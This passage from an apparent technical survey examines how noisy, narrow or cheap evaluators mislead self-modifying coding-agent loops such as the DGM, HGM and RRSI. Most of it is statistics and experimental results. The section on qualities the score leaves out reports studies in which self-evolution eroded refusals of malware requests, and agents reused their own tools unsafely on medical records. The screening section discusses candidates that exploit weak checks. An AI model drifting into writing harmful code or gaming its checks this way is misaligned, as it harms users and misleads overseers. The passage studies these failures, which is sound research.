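on average. If $s$ and $e$ are both 6.3 points, luck accounts for about 11 of the 22 points by which the best of 80 versions leads the average.

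Testing on more tasks later corrects only part of the error if the earlier results still count. The DGM's 200 tasks include the first 60. A version that gained 15 points by luck on those 60 and performs exactly as expected on the other 140 still scores about 4.5 points too high.

### Testing every version on the same tasks

The 15-point figure assumes that each version faces its own random tasks, so their errors are independent. In practice all versions attempt the same tasks, which changes the result.

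Suppose Mender's 60 tasks include 18 that every version solves, 30 that no version solves, and 12 that each version solves half the time. The average is still 24 out of 60, or 40%. But luck now affects only 12 tasks, and the best of 80 versions will solve about 28 in all, or 47%. The excess falls from 15 points to about 7.

The rest of the error is shared by all versions. Another 60 tasks from the same source might include 22 easy ones instead of 18, and every version's score would rise. This shared error doesn't change which version wins or grow as the loop tries more versions, but it makes the winning score less reliable, because a run uses only one set of tasks and can't average the error out over several.

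Hu and Tang measured this split in loops that rewrite a language model's instructions. When they compared new instructions with the current ones on the same items, 44% to 60% of the error variance was specific to each candidate, and the rest was shared. If the candidates were equally good, the shared error would make the winner's curse about a quarter to a third smaller than the formula for independent errors predicts.

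### How large the curse is in practice

In Hu and Tang's main experiment, small language models improved their own instructions for three jobs: classifying questions, classifying bank customers' queries and solving school mathematics problems. In each round, the model wrote four new versions of its instructions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a set of selection items. The researchers also scored the results on 600 items not used for selection. The final score on the selection items was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on those 600 when the loop used 16 selection items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it used 256.

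The gap matters most when little real improvement is left to find. Hu and Tang restarted the loop with a newer model and instructions that already worked well. Across the four planned runs for each setting, the average reported gains with 16 items were 12.5 points on the question task and 14.1 on the banking task. True performance fell by 2.2 points on the question task and did not change on the banking task.

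However, a noisy score doesn't always produce a worse agent. On the question task in the main experiment, loops with 256 items produced better instructions than loops with 16. But Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a program that improves prompts by having a model reflect on failures, with a fixed limit of 2,250 scoring calls. That was enough to build a pool of 91 candidates with 16 items, but only 9 with 256. The true gains on the question task were nearly the same, at 18.5 and 19.0 points. The larger search made up for the poorer measurements, but the score on 16 items overstated the gain by 26.5 points.

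Correcting the reported gain takes fairly few evaluations. Scoring the starting instructions and a late version on 64 unused items took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number a 16-item loop uses to score its candidates. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. These experiments didn't include coding agents, whose results also vary from one run to the next. Hu and Tang expect a larger winner's curse where that variation is specific to each candidate.

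### The Polyglot subset and the full benchmark

In the DGM's Polyglot experiment, the gain shrank by nearly a third on a larger test. On the 50 tasks used for selection, the score rose 24 points, from 14.0% to 38.0%. Zhang and colleagues then ran the first agent and the best agent on the full benchmark of 225 exercises, where the score rose 16.5 points, from 14.2% to 30.7%.

Luck could explain all of this. An agent with a true success rate of 30.7% has a standard error of 6.5 points on 50 tasks, so a score of 38% is slightly more than one standard error above the true rate. That would be unremarkable even for an agent picked at random, and this one was picked as the best of many, which makes a lucky score more likely.

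Overfitting could also explain the difference. Every change to the agent started from a failure on one of the 50 selection tasks, and a prompt or tool that suits those tasks particularly well would help less on the other 175. The full benchmark includes the 50 selection tasks, which makes the difference look smaller than it is. If the agent solved the same 19 selection tasks again, it solved about 29% of the rest of the benchmark.

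Running the final agent several more times on the same 50 tasks would help separate the two explanations. If the score fell to about 31%, that would point to luck in individual runs. If it stayed near 38%, either the changes had become too specific to these tasks or the tasks happened to suit this agent.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the whole Polyglot search three times. The best scores averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. This shows that the search reliably reaches such scores on the subset, but not that the scores are accurate, because each is again the best of many. The best score among 40 equally good agents would also vary little between searches, with a standard deviation of about 3 points on a 50-task test.

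Noise has been mistaken for overfitting before. Earlier researchers studied agents that enter Kaggle competitions, which are public contests in building predictive models. They found that results on the final test peaked and then declined as the search went on, and they attributed the decline to overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues reproduced the decline when agents chose their own data splits and reported their own scores. They then fixed one split for the whole search, hid its answers and scored every candidate outside the agent's environment. The decline disappeared, and the agents were still improving after 72 hours.

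Hambardzumyan and colleagues also compared choosing the final model by its score on the data that guided the search with choosing it by its score on data the search never used. Overfitting to the search data should have made the first method clearly worse, but the difference was marginal. They conclude that inconsistent measurement, including lucky splits and bugs in scoring code, caused the earlier decline. Their result means that a gain that shrinks on new tasks is weak evidence of overfitting until someone has measured the noise. It doesn't settle the Polyglot case, which involved a fixed test and changes to the agent itself.

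### Cheap substitutes

Larger samples reduce noise, but they don't correct a test that measures something slightly different from what the designers want. Every substitute for the full evaluation leaves something out, so changes that do harm only in the omitted part look like improvements.

The simplest substitute is an easier set of tasks. MLE-Bench, a benchmark built from 75 Kaggle competitions, has an official "lite" set of 22 for researchers who can't run all 75. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* used this set. Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose a different set of 30 because the lite set consists mainly of low-complexity competitions. A loop that tests only on easy competitions favours agents that apply a standard method quickly and carefully, and does little to reward the long experiments that a hard competition may need.

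**Short training runs** replace long ones in autoresearch, a project the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. According to The New Guard, a hobbyist site, an agent edits the script that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the model has improved. The loop is much like Mender's, except that the agent edits a training script instead of its own scaffold.

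Five minutes of training can't show what happens later in a run, or what matters only in larger models. Because the limit is on time and not on training steps, the test favours changes that fit more steps into five minutes, such as a smaller or faster network. It also favours settings that learn quickly at first over those that start slowly but end up better.

The substitute nevertheless worked well for Karpathy. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), a blog report, the agent tried about 700 changes to a 12-layer model in two days and found about 20 that helped. Those changes also improved a 24-layer model. The time to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Karpathy wrote on Hacker News (2026) that a second round cut it to 1.65 hours, partly by changing the network's architecture.

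So the 20 changes can't all have been luck, though a few could have been useless. The test also suited Karpathy's goal unusually well, because his final measure was a training time and a bias towards speed did little harm. Five-minute runs would be a poorer guide for a company that trains one model for months and cares mainly about its final quality.

**Simulators** replace systems that are too slow, costly or dangerous to use in every test. Suppose one of Mender's projects sends requests to a payment service, and the tests replace that service with a simulator that always replies correctly and immediately. The real service sometimes fails to answer, or answers twice. If Mender deletes the code that handles these cases, the project becomes shorter and faster and still passes every test. Simulators therefore favour changes that remove protection against failures they don't reproduce, as well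 as changes that rely on their quirks, such as replies that always arrive in the same order.

**Language model judges** replace experts. A judge can read one of Mender's patches in seconds, but it usually lacks the background knowledge a maintainer has, such as why an odd piece of code exists or which users depend on it. It therefore favours patches that make sense on their own over patches that fit the project's history. It also rewards good presentation.

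A judge that usually agrees with the experts can still be a poor replacement for them. Suppose maintainers would accept one patch in ten, and the judge is right about 80% of the good patches and 80% of the bad ones. It would then pass 26% of all patches, and 69% of those would be bad. The judge could still be useful as a filter. If maintainers reviewed only the patches it passed, they would have about three quarters less to read but would lose a fifth of the good patches.

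**Early stopping** ends a test once a version looks unpromising, so it favours versions that do well on the first tasks. The DGM tests versions in stages this way, and the size of the first sample largely determines how many good versions it loses. A version with a true success rate of 50% has about an 8% chance of missing the 40% threshold on 60 SWE-bench tasks. The Polyglot threshold is much less reliable because it depends on only ten tasks. If those ten were typical of the benchmark, an agent with the final winner's true success rate of about 31% would pass only about one time in six.

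Time limits on single tasks are also a form of early stopping that favours fast agents over thorough ones. In the larger of two experiments with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the DGM, researchers raised the limit from one hour to five because they feared the shorter limit would eliminate stronger agents.

### Separating new versions from new tests

The DGM tests each new agent on a whole batch of tasks immediately after creating it. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent that fails nine tasks in a row still gets more tests, while an older agent with some successes gets none. At each step, their system, the HGM, either creates one new agent or tests one existing agent on one task.

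HGM creates a new agent whenever the number of agents is no larger than $N^{0.6}$, where $N$ is the number of tests so far, and otherwise runs another test. This allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and about 55 after 800. HGM therefore adds agents quickly at first and later spends a growing share of its steps on testing.

The HGM decides which agent to test using Thompson sampling, a standard method for dividing trials among uncertain options. For each agent, it draws a random number from a probability distribution based on the agent's successes and failures so far, then tests the agent with the highest number on the next task. The number is usually around 0.1 for an agent with no successes in nine attempts, and around 0.5 for one with five successes in nine. The failing agent rarely gets another test, but no fixed threshold excludes it. The draws become less random as the budget runs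 out, so the last tests go mostly to the strongest agents. The HGM chooses which agent to modify in a similar way, but also counts the results of each agent's descendants.

Agents therefore finish with very different numbers of tests, and picking the highest average would favour those with a few lucky results. The HGM instead ranks each agent by a low percentile of the estimated probability distribution for its true success rate. At the 1st percentile, an agent that solved 5 out of 5 tasks scores about 46%, while one that solved 40 out of 50 scores about 64%. This reduces the advantage of agents with few tests, although the winner may still owe part of its rank to luck because it is chosen from many agents.

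Running many steps in parallel also introduced a bias. Easy tasks tend to finish sooner, so an agent's first results come mostly from them. Many agents had perfect records after ten results, but their averages then dropped quickly. Wang and colleagues could barely detect the effect in agents with more than 50 results.

They compared the HGM with the DGM using the same starting agent, the same language models and 800 task evaluations each.

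| | DGM | HGM |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench subset: computing time | 1,231 CPU-hours | 517 CPU-hours |
| SWE-bench subset: final score | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| Polyglot: computing time | 2,385 CPU-hours | 347 CPU-hours |
| Polyglot: final score | 27.1% | 30.5% |

The HGM used 2.4 times less computing time than the DGM on SWE-bench and 6.9 times less on Polyglot. Both systems ran 800 evaluations, so the saving didn't come from running fewer tests. The figures include time when reserved processors sat idle, and the HGM starts a new step as soon as a processor becomes free. Language-model fees, which made up much of the DGM's original cost, may not fall by the same factor.

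The evidence that the HGM finds better agents is weaker. On the 60-task SWE-bench subset, its final agent solved 34 tasks and the DGM's solved 32, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a test that size.

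## Narrow evaluators: gains that do not carry over

A narrow evaluator can mislead a self-modifying loop even if every score it gives is correct. Its tasks may all be of one kind, or it may not measure qualities such as safety and ease of maintenance. It may also measure how well a version of Mender fixes bugs, which may be a different skill from rewriting Mender to make later versions better.

### From one benchmark to another

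Zhang and colleagues tested how far the DGM's gains carried over by running the best agent from each search on the other benchmark and by replacing the agent's language model.

| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
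| Polyglot | Polyglot, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved on Polyglot, which scored 30.7%. In the other direction, the agent evolved on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the agent evolved on SWE-bench. If the scores before and after come from 200 tasks, as the figures suggest, the 4.5-point gain is nine tasks, which could be luck. One possible reason for the asymmetry is that SWE-bench tasks often require edits to several files in a large project, whereas a Polyglot exercise mostly involves writing one file from scratch.

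The results for other models are just as uneven. The scaffold evolved on SWE-bench helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet even more than it helped the model used in the search. With the scaffold that the DGM evolved on Polyglot using o3-mini, each Claude model solved about three more of the 225 exercises. Zhang and colleagues also take this as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The Claude models may also have needed the changes less, since they started above o3-mini's final score.

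A separate search used mainly Python tasks from Polyglot. Its best agent did slightly better on Python than an agent evolved on all the languages, but worse on the others. It still far outperformed the starting agent on languages that were not in its search tasks.

These results rule out the idea that the SWE-bench agent had learned only habits that suit Django and Sphinx. They don't show that its gains extend beyond short programming jobs with automatic tests, because both benchmarks consist of such jobs. A habit of writing the least code that passes the tests would carry over between them. The starting agent was also deliberately simple, so part of the gain came from adding features that would help almost any coding agent, such as an editor that can replace a single passage.

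Wang and colleagues ran the HGM with a stronger starting agent for 8,000 evaluations on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. They then tested the agent on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of 300 tasks, leaving out the 93 that also appear in Verified. On the remaining 207, they report a rise from 34.8% to 40.1%, or 11 more tasks. About two thirds of the gain carried over to unseen tasks of the same kind, although a difference of 11 tasks is uncertain.

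### A better scaffold or just more attempts?

The DGM's changes include a routine that tries a task several times and picks the best result. This will raise the score on almost any benchmark, but running the original agent several times could give a similar benefit. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared scaffold evolution with repeated runs of the original agent on the same budget.

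Two experiments tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The starting scaffold had a single tool for running shell commands. The experiments compared four methods, each with five attempts per task. The first made independent attempts, the second built each attempt on the last, the third evolved one scaffold for all tasks over five rounds, and the fourth revised the scaffold separately for each task. In one experiment, the agent had to judge its own work. In the other, the benchmark's tests provided feedback and identified successful attempts.

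| Use of the budget | Without tests | With tests, solved in any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original scaffold | 68.2% | – |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Each attempt builds on the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Evolve one scaffold for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Revise the scaffold for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Evolving a shared scaffold came last in both experiments. With tests, the five rounds of evolution together solved fewer tasks than five attempts with an unchanged scaffold. With only one attempt per task, the evolved scaffold solved 69.7%, compared with 67.6% for the original in that experiment.

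This comparison somewhat disadvantages evolution. Repeated attempts must be run again on every new task, and they require a way to recognise the successful one, whereas a better scaffold remains useful after the search ends. Wang, Zhu and colleagues therefore also split the benchmark into 45 tasks for evolving the scaffold, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for a final test. On those 34 tasks, the evolved scaffold gained 1.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, made no difference with GPT-5.4, and lost 1.4 points with GPT-5.4 mini. The average score across the three models was 63.2% both before and after evolution.

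They interpret this as severe overfitting to the training tasks, but the results only partly support that. Even when the same tasks were used for evolution and testing, the scaffold raised the single-attempt score by just 2.1 points, so there was little gain to lose. With 34 tasks and two runs per model, the experiment could also have missed a real improvement of a few points. It does show that five rounds of one published method produced no sizeable reusable improvement in models that already did well with only a shell.

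Evolution worked much better on long games with unfamiliar rules. In the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to discover the rules and goals by playing. Letting the agent revise its scaffold during play raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2. Scores are on a scale based on human efficiency. The agents wrote their own tools, such as one that compares successive screens. Each game had its own scaffold, so the gains did not have to carry over to other games, and a narrow test does no harm when the agent will be used only on what it tests.

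### Which models benefit

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, measured gains on new tasks differently, by giving agents a stream of tasks and scoring each one before its log could influence the scaffold. A second model, the evolver, used the logs to update the scaffold. The experiments covered SWE-bench Verified and two benchmarks of tool use and written skills, with six models as agents and seven as evolvers.

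The gains were real but depended heavily on the agent's model. On SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 74.2% and gained 2.6 points. Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, started at 20.7% and gained 19.3 points. Qwen3-32B started at 3.6% and gained only 4.4 points, despite having the most room to improve. These figures are slightly generous because each is the best result from three evolvers, so part of the gain may be luck. But they also average over the whole stream, including early tasks that the agent attempted before the scaffold had changed much, which tends to lower them.

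Strong models probably gained little because they already solved most of what they could. Weak models often failed to use what the scaffold provided. On the benchmark of written skills, Qwen3-32B opened at least one skill file in 25% of its runs, compared with 96% for Opus 4.6. When it opened one, it followed the instructions 14% of the time, compared with 76% for Opus 4.6. Testing with a single model is also narrow, because the same kind of scaffold change can add 19 points to one model's score and almost nothing to another's. The DGM's large gains came from agents that started at 20% or below, which had plenty of room to improve.

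Some studies report more transfer. *HarnessBank* (2026) did not use its test tasks until the search had chosen a winner, then scored that winner on them once. It found six statistically significant gains on tasks the agent had never seen. *Self-Harness* (2026) reports gains on both training and held-out tasks in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. Its acceptance rule is meant to block edits that improve results on one group of tasks but worsen them on the other. The held-out tasks therefore seem to have influenced selection, which makes them a weaker test of transfer.

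How much the new tasks differ from the old ones probably explains much of the disagreement. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes a scaffold that evolved over four rounds on three tasks about making computer systems faster. It helped most on those three tasks, but also on others in the same family and with another model. It brought no clear gain on unrelated kinds of research task.

### Qualities the score leaves out

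Even a test with tasks from every field can fail to measure some qualities of the work. Mender's tests pass whether it repairs a shared function or pastes the same fix into five places. If repairing the shared function takes longer, selection will favour versions that paste the fix. Zhang and colleagues warn that when a benchmark omits safety or robustness, a self-improvement loop could make an agent less safe or less robust over successive generations.

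*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) looked for such losses in existing systems. Two of its experiments changed only the parts of the agent outside the model and measured safety before and after with RedCode-Gen, a set of requests to write harmful programs.

The first system, SE-Agent, writes down strategies from its past attempts and reads them when it starts a new task. Shao and colleagues ran it with Qwen3-Coder-480B for three rounds on SWE-bench Verified. The agent's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 99.4% before the rounds to 54.4% with the strategies in its prompt. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. For the remaining quarter, it neither refused nor produced working code.

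The second system, AFlow, searches for a better sequence of model calls. It started from a workflow in which the model answers directly, and spent 20 rounds optimising it on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The final workflow, which looked harmless, generated three answers and had the model combine them into one. The combining step favoured detailed and complete answers. That is sensible for an ordinary programming task, but when the request was to write malware, it meant choosing a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message.

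HumanEval and SWE-bench contain no harmful requests, so a system that stopped refusing them lost no points on either benchmark. In both experiments, the damage occurred without a faulty score, an exploit or a malicious user during the search. It is less clear how much of the damage came from selection. SE-Agent's result compares a prompt containing the strategies with one without them, and any long block of coding advice might make a model more willing to write code.

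Tools can carry similar risks. In 25 cases, Shao and colleagues had agents build a tool for a harmless job and then gave them a related job where security mattered. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. One agent built a tool to remove personal details from customer records, then used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. The study did not measure how often agents acted unsafely before the tools existed, so it doesn't show how much self-modification adds to the problem.

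Simple warnings helped only partly. Telling SE-Agent to treat its stored strategies as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Adding a safety instruction to AFlow's combining step raised AFlow's refusal rate from 5.6% to 13.1%. Both rates remained far below their starting values.

### Present skill and future improvement

The DGM uses a coding score to choose parents, on the assumption that a better coder is also better at editing its own code. One comparison gives some support for this. The original agent made all the edits, so better coders never modified anything, and the final score was 39.0% on SWE-bench instead of 50.0%, and 28.0% on Polyglot instead of 38.0%.

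But an agent can be good at benchmark tasks and poor at producing better descendants. A version of Mender that handles every known kind of bug with its own special rule may score well and be very hard to modify. Wang and colleagues designed the HGM around this problem. They borrow the biological term "clade" for an agent together with all its descendants, and judge an agent by the best member its clade is expected to contain when the search ends:

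$$\mathrm{CMP}(a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'\in C(a)}U(a')\right]$$

CMP stands for "clade-metaproductivity". $C(a)$ is the clade of agent $a$ at the end of the search, $U$ is an agent's true success rate, and the expectation covers the different ways the search might continue. This form assumes that the search can identify the best agent at the end. Wang and colleagues proved that knowing CMP exactly would be enough to implement a Gödel Machine, provided that only the final agent's performance matters, tests are repeatable, proofs use no resources and every modification uses the same amount.

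Nobody can know it exactly, so the HGM estimates it from the tests run so far:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a)=\frac{\text{tasks passed by all agents in the clade}}{\text{tasks attempted by all agents in the clade}}$$

Suppose Mender-20 fixes 30 of 60 bugs, but its two children fix only 24 and 21. Its clade has passed 75 of 180 tests, or 42%. Mender-23 fixes 24, but its children fix 30 and 33, so its clade has passed 48%. The DGM's formula would make Mender-20 the likelier parent, while the HGM would usually pick Mender-23.

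To see which measure predicts better, Wang and colleagues examined the family trees from finished searches. They correlated the number each search had used to judge an agent with the best score among that agent's descendants. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean none. They included SICA, another self-modifying coding agent that, like the DGM, relies on an agent's own score. For the HGM, they left the branch containing the best descendant out of the estimate, which would otherwise have been partly based on the result it was meant to predict.

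| Search | Number used to judge an agent | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | Its own score | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| SICA | Its own score | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| HGM | Its clade's pass rate | 0.778 | 0.626 |

Agents with more tests count for more in these correlations. Without this weighting, HGM's lead is small on SWE-bench (0.512, against 0.406 and 0.444) and larger on Polyglot.

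An agent's own score evidently predicts its descendants' success poorly, but this is partly because scores are noisy. If half the variation in scores were luck, even a perfect link between ability and descendants' success would produce a correlation of only about 0.7. A clade's pass rate pools many more tests, so it would predict better even if coding and self-improvement were the same skill. The figures also come from three separate searches with different agents. HGM gives more children to agents from successful clades, and the best of many children tends to score higher than the best of a few, which could raise HGM's correlation.

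Two other studies suggest that the skills differ. Lin and colleagues found that stronger models were not reliably better at updating scaffolds. Averaged over three agents, the gains from the best and worst evolvers (the models that write the updates) differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark. On the skills benchmark, the small Qwen3.5-9B produced a gain of 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6. These evolvers wrote prompts, memories and skill files, which may require less programming ability than changing an agent's code.

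In the experiments with DGM-Hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues measured the skill directly by keeping the editing agent fixed and recording how much improvement it achieved within 50 new versions. They tested it on a new task, grading solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems. Editing agents from the original DGM achieved about zero improvement, whether or not they had first evolved on other tasks. Those from DGM-Hyperagents, which can also rewrite the step that proposes changes, achieved a large improvement after evolving on other tasks.

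The clade measure predicts which lineages will later do well on the same benchmark. It doesn't make that benchmark broader, so a lineage that grows steadily less safe can still have an excellent clade score.

### Regularisation

In machine learning, regularisation restricts or penalises complexity so that a system fits its training data less closely and does better on new data. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to scaffold evolution. It leaves every part of the scaffold open to change but restricts how the search uses its scores.

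Some of the restrictions apply to proposals. Early candidates may combine several edits, but later ones are allowed fewer, which makes it easier to tell which edit changed the score. The proposing model also sees a record of what earlier rounds tried and rejected. If progress stalls, it has to use some of its edits on components it hasn't changed yet.

Other restrictions apply when the search decides what to keep. Before any test, a language model reads the edit and rejects it if it contains task names, answers or other details specific to the benchmark. Xia and colleagues also test the unchanged scaffold repeatedly to learn how much its score varies by chance. A candidate that falls below the best score so far by more than this margin is out. If it beats the current scaffold by more than the margin, it must also justify its cost:

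$$\Delta C\le\beta_0+\beta_1\,\Delta S$$

Here $\Delta S$ is the gain in score, $\Delta C$ is the relative increase in tokens (the units of text a model processes), and the two constants determine how large an increase is allowed for a given gain. If Mender's designers allowed 5% more tokens regardless of the gain and another 4% per point gained, a three-point gain could increase token use by up to 17%. Components that stop producing gains become candidates for deletion.

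In the main comparison, Xia and colleagues evolved a scaffold on 120 legal tasks from a benchmark called Harvey LAB, then tested it on 40 other Harvey LAB tasks and on three benchmarks of office and professional work.

| Version | Legal tasks used for selection | Other legal tasks | Average of three other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
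| Evolution without restrictions | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
| Restrictions on proposals only | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 | 3.59 million |
| Restrictions on acceptance only | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 | 2.69 million |
| RRSI, with both | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

Unrestricted evolution gained 3.4 points on the selection tasks but only 0.6 on the other benchmarks, while RRSI gained 1.1 points on the selection tasks and 3.9 on the other benchmarks. The evolved versions scored almost the same on the other legal tasks, so testing on new tasks from the same benchmark would not have shown which scaffold was more widely useful. Four earlier evolution methods showed much the same pattern as unrestricted evolution, and two of them scored below the original scaffold on the other benchmarks.

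Language models judged the legal tasks and at least two of the other benchmarks, so RRSI might have learned to write in a way that these models score highly. Xia and colleagues therefore also evolved a scaffold for engineering design, which simulators grade, and it gained 4.3 points on a benchmark not used in the search. In coding, a scaffold evolved on Terminal-Bench gained 6.0 points there and 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified.

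RRSI still used 55% more tokens than the original scaffold. Its comparisons don't include the original scaffold with the same extra tokens, which is the test that evolution failed in the experiments by Wang, Zhu and colleagues. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) instead broadens the evaluation by drawing every training batch from five benchmarks in different fields, so that an edit has to work for all of them. Neither approach would have caught AFlow's loss of refusals unless someone had put harmful requests among the tasks.

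## Trading off strength, cost and breadth

Adding harmful requests to Mender's tests would make them broader, but every new version would then have to attempt them. As Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, testing $M$ candidates on $N$ tasks takes $MN$ runs. If each run costs $c$, the budget is

$$B = M \times N \times c$$

A broader evaluator needs a larger $N$, and a stronger one usually has a higher $c$. On a fixed budget, either change reduces the number of candidates that can be evaluated.

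If noise is the evaluator's only fault, giving up candidates costs little. Suppose again that the true abilities of Mender's versions have a standard deviation of 6.3 points, and that the error of a score on 60 tasks is equally large. There are several ways to spend 4,800 runs:

| Versions | Tasks for each | True lead of the winner over the average version |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 30 | 9.7 points |
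| 80 | 60 | 10.8 points |
| 40 | 120 | 11.1 points |
| 20 | 240 | 10.5 points |

The best of 80 versions is only slightly better than the best of 40, so halving their number to double the tests roughly breaks even. (The calculation treats versions as independent draws. In a real loop each version is also a possible parent, which is a reason to keep more of them.)

Removing a weak check's flaws takes a stronger check, however, which may cost many times as much per candidate.

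### Two-stage screening

Suppose Mender's designers have 100 candidates and a budget of 300 units. A weak check, which runs the project's own tests, uses 1 unit per candidate. A strong check, in which maintainers read the patches, uses 20 units per candidate. Five candidates exploit the weak check and take the top five places in its ranking.

The table shows the selected candidate's quality in standard deviations above the average honest candidate. It assumes that exploiters are worthless, the strong check is always right, and weak scores correlate at 0.7 with quality among honest candidates.

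| Use of the budget | 5 exploiters | 20 exploiters |
|---|---|---|
| Weak check on all, no strong checks | An exploiter wins | An exploiter wins |
| Weak check on all, strong check on the top 10 | 2.3 | No usable candidate |
| Strong check on 15 at random | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Weak check on all, strong check on the top 8 and 2 at random | 2.2 | 0.4 |

Two-stage screening works well with five exploiters, because the strong check rejects them and leaves five honest candidates that all did well on the weak check. Fifteen strong checks on randomly chosen candidates cost the same 300 and cover about 14 honest candidates, but these are of ordinary quality, and the best of the 100 has only a 15% chance of being among them.

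If there are 20 exploiters, they fill the top ten, so no honest candidate reaches the second stage. Reaching the first one would take 21 strong checks and a total budget of 520.

Screening therefore needs more strong checks than there are exploiters at the top of the ranking. The weak check must also rank honest candidates, but only roughly. With five exploiters, screening beats strong checks on 15 random candidates as long as the correlation is above about 0.3. The number of exploiters is the greater worry in a long search, because it tends to grow with the number of candidates while the budget for strong checks stays the same.

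Moving two strong checks from the top ten to random candidates does little harm when there are few exploiters. When there are 20, it gives a 98% chance of finding at least one honest candidate, though probably a mediocre one. Random checks also show how well weak scores predict strong ones across the whole range. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), on AI agents for robotics and other physical tasks, judges any cheap proxy by how well it predicts the later outcome as well as by how much it costs to run. Random checks can also show whether the weak check rejects good work, which checking only the top candidates can't reveal. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a judge that favors familiar edits can suppress the unusual branches that an archive is meant to preserve.

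### Screening in self-modifying loops

The DGM's staged tests already screen out weak versions, but every stage uses the same kind of task. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026) added a different kind of check in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*. In their system, SIFT, a language model judge reads the source code of two versions and picks the better one, without seeing any benchmark tasks. Each new version faces up to ten strong earlier ones. Ten comparisons cost about $0.44, while a 50-task Polyglot test costs $6. SIFT then gives each version a strength $\theta$ that best explains the wins and losses, on the assumption that version $i$ beats version $j$ with probability

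$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i+\theta_j}$$

These strengths help decide which versions become parents and which get the expensive tests first. With o3-mini as the coding model, SIFT reached 35.1% on the full Polyglot benchmark within 30 new versions, compared with 29.8% without the judge and 30.7% for the DGM after 80 versions. Three repeats scored between 32.0% and 35.6%.

Fu and colleagues also tested two judges on Terminal-Bench. Each judge's rankings correlated at about 0.7 with scores on the full benchmark. Within each judge's own top five, however, the stronger judge ordered every pair correctly, while the weaker one ordered only half correctly, as expected by chance. This is thin evidence because there was only one search per judge, but it suggests using a cheap judge to shortlist candidates and a better evaluator to choose among them.

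A cheap check can also catch faults that an expensive one misses. In the search with the stronger judge, the version with the highest test score solved 19 of 50 tasks, and the version the judge rated highest solved 18. Over three runs of the full benchmark, the version with the highest test score averaged 28.1%, slightly below the starting agent's 29.2%, while the judge's top-rated version averaged 36.7%. The judge had detected from the code that the other version's main addition, a routine for checking its own work, was switched off by default.

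*Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of dividing an evaluation budget, using two evolution systems, ShinkaEvolve and AdaEvolve, on four benchmarks of reading, fact-checking and following instructions. Each run proposed 80 scaffolds and had 300 tasks for search and selection. The scores below are averages on separate test tasks, and costs are shares of the cost of running every proposal on all 300 tasks.

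| Policy | ShinkaEvolve: cost | ShinkaEvolve: score | AdaEvolve: cost | AdaEvolve: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evaluation | 0% | 50.4 | 0% | 59.1 |
| No evaluation during the search, staged selection at the end | 22% | 67.8 | 23% | 64.0 |
| 60 tasks for every scaffold, all 300 for the most promising | 47% | 69.5 | 56% | 70.1 |
| All 300 tasks for every scaffold | 84% | 69.7 | 99% | 70.9 |
| EvalAlloc | 44% | 70.8 | 46% | 72.3 |

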